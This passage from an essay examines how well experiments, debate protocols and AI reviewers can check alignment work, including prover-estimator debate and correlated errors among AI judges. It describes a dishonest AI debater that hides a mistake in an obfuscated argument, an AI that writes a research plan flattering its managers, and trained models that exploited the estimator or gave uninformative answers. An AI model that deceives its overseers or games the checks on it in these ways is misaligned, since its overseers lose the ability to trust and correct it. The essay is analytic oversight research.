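This contrast between the two fields is easy to exaggerate, because much safety research is experimental. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number has improved. In ordinary science, they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they mostly have to think and argue, and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

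Much alignment research is like ordinary science, and in some ways it is easier than biology because researchers can look inside an AI model, repeat an experiment as often as they like, and get results quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked in a separate audit that used longer conversations, and on a model 4.5 times larger. If the original improvement had been an accident of the first test, these later tests could have revealed that, even if nobody had found a flaw in the agents' reasoning. But the tests couldn't show how a much more capable model would behave in situations with real consequences.

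Capabilities research contains many claims that nobody tests. A company may believe the wrong explanation of why a method works, and never discover this because the method does work. Or a faulty experiment may persuade it to abandon a good idea. Use exposes false reports of success much more reliably than false reports of failure, because nobody uses a model that was never built. Carlsmith also imagines an AI system writing a company's overall research plan and playing to its managers' existing beliefs, in which case the plan might take years to fail.

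Somebody also has to ask whether an experiment measures the right thing. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably have produced the same two figures. The reader thought that one figure rested on a false assumption, apparently that the signals are reabsorbed as soon as they leave the gap between the cells, and expected some alignment experiments to have similar faults.

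Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests such an explanation, others can usually test it. The reader agreed that this works when an AI reports something missing from a study. But there is no similar way to confirm an AI's claim that nothing is missing, or that a list of assumptions is complete.

An outsider may be more likely to notice what a field's own checks miss. A reader commenting on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gave the example of aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the autopilot met its specification, and researchers who studied human behaviour had to explain how pilots lose track of what an automatic system is doing.

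The fields therefore differ only in degree. Both contain claims that an experiment can settle and claims that it can't, but a company that wants to show its next system is safe will eventually have to rely on some of the second kind.

### An error that neither side can find

One proposal for checking work that is too long or difficult for people is to have two AI systems debate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI defends the change and the other attacks it. They narrow their disagreement to a single fact, such as which version of a library the program uses. A person can check that fact without understanding the rest of the change.

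This assumes that the critic can find the weak point. In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues reported that critics often couldn't. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer without either side knowing where the mistake was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a number of several hundred digits is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that each contains no factor. The honest critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. If the critic guesses, the debater divides that range into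 ten more, and the critic faces the same problem again.

The critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, complicated argument that is correct. In either case, almost any step the judge checks is right. The judge could be certain only by checking every step, which the debate was meant to avoid. The Kepler referees were in a similar position, even without an opponent who could make the argument longer.

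A judge with unlimited time could find the error in an obfuscated argument, unlike Thompson's sabotage, which left no trace in the source code. But in any amount of time that a laboratory could realistically allow, the judge might do little better than guess.

### Winning without finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. In their version, one AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. Another AI, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains points in proportion to the size of the error if it is right about the direction, and loses points if it is wrong.

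Suppose Alice presents ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that the estimate is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time, she loses 0.9. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so she gets nothing from having hidden the mistake. Bob only had to be honest about not knowing where it was. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average reward for false claims close to zero with computing effort not too much greater than hers.

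The result assumes that an honest Alice can answer every smaller question in her argument, that the human judge is right about the simple claims at the end, and that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. Irving says in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

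The most restrictive assumption is stability. It requires that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of those positive findings to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with several independent lines of evidence is usually stable.

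A long proof in which every step matters is much less stable. If Alice keeps dividing a proof of a million steps in half, she needs about 20 rounds to reach a single step. An error in either half invalidates the whole proof, so ρ is 2 in each round. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. Here that is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million, which is very hard to distinguish from the zero that a dishonest prover would get. In such a case, the theorem doesn't guarantee any less work than checking every step.

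The protocol may reject an honest argument that is unstable, which is the cautious choice. But in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said that the protocol didn't solve the examples that had led to the problem. A judge could always have rejected every argument that might contain a hidden error, and the difficult part was accepting the correct ones. Barnes wanted more experiments in which well-trained human judges study the arguments closely, and wanted researchers to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just slightly more often than without the debate.

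Irving also accepted that the method could fail if human judges share a systematic bias. He was particularly concerned about its use for safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

The main theorem itself was wrong in an early version of the paper because of how it defined stability. Three people who later joined the paper as authors found and fixed the error. The current version is dated July 2026.

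In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train AI models with the full protocol, using questions about long passages of text. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or stopped saying anything informative, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the ideal players the theory assumes and the models training produces. But they used a model with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they trained the estimator to match another AI's verdicts instead of giving it the rewards the theory prescribes. Their result shows that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but it is weak evidence about how larger models would do.

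### Would better AI reviewers solve the problem?

AI systems have already found flaws that people missed for years, so they don't share every human blind spot. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging individual comments from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. They rated the AI reviews as competitive with those of the best human reviewers and found that the AIs made some valid criticisms the humans had missed. But the AI reviewers repeated each other's points far more than the human reviewers did.

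In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI models and review tools. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 61 and 71 percent of planted errors in astrophysics papers, and 77 and 81 percent in machine-learning papers. The best systems in both studies found a much larger share than the three in ten that human reviewers found for the British Medical Journal, but the papers and errors were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

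Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the extra runs found no more errors. Longer reasoning didn't clearly help either. It raised GPT-5.5's score from 66 to 71 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 60 to 56, and Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. Using different systems helped much more, and the 11 together found 93 errors. A single model seemed unlikely to find the errors it had missed through more runs or longer reasoning, although different settings might have changed that.

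Litvak made the errors harder because the first set was too easy, so the scores depend on how hard the errors were. Litvak also checked only some of the errors by hand and did not measure how many of the systems' other comments were wrong. A system can find more errors by flagging more things, and the most successful systems tended to make more comments.

Combining different AI systems has limits too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from three companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors, ρ̄, averaged 0.56. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges to which n judges are equivalent as

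n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

which here is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges gave about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the questions, when independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together.

Better models may make this worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones had more correlated errors. This may be partly because the questions good models still get wrong are hard, as with the students' missile-defence programs. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, estimated from weaker models' results, most of the correlation remained.

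Weaker models make mistakes that are more independent, but they also make more mistakes overall. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to a panel of six leading ones. This doubled the panel's estimated number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90 to 91.5 percent. The three leading models from different companies scored 93.3 percent without the weaker judges.

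None of the systems in Litvak's study found the last seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by removing something from the paper. In one case, Litvak removed the authors' assurance that they had reported every measurement and every participant they had excluded. Without it, they might have left out results that didn't suit them. A journal could close this gap by requiring every author to say whether they had reported these things, but its form would cover only the omissions that somebody had already thought of.
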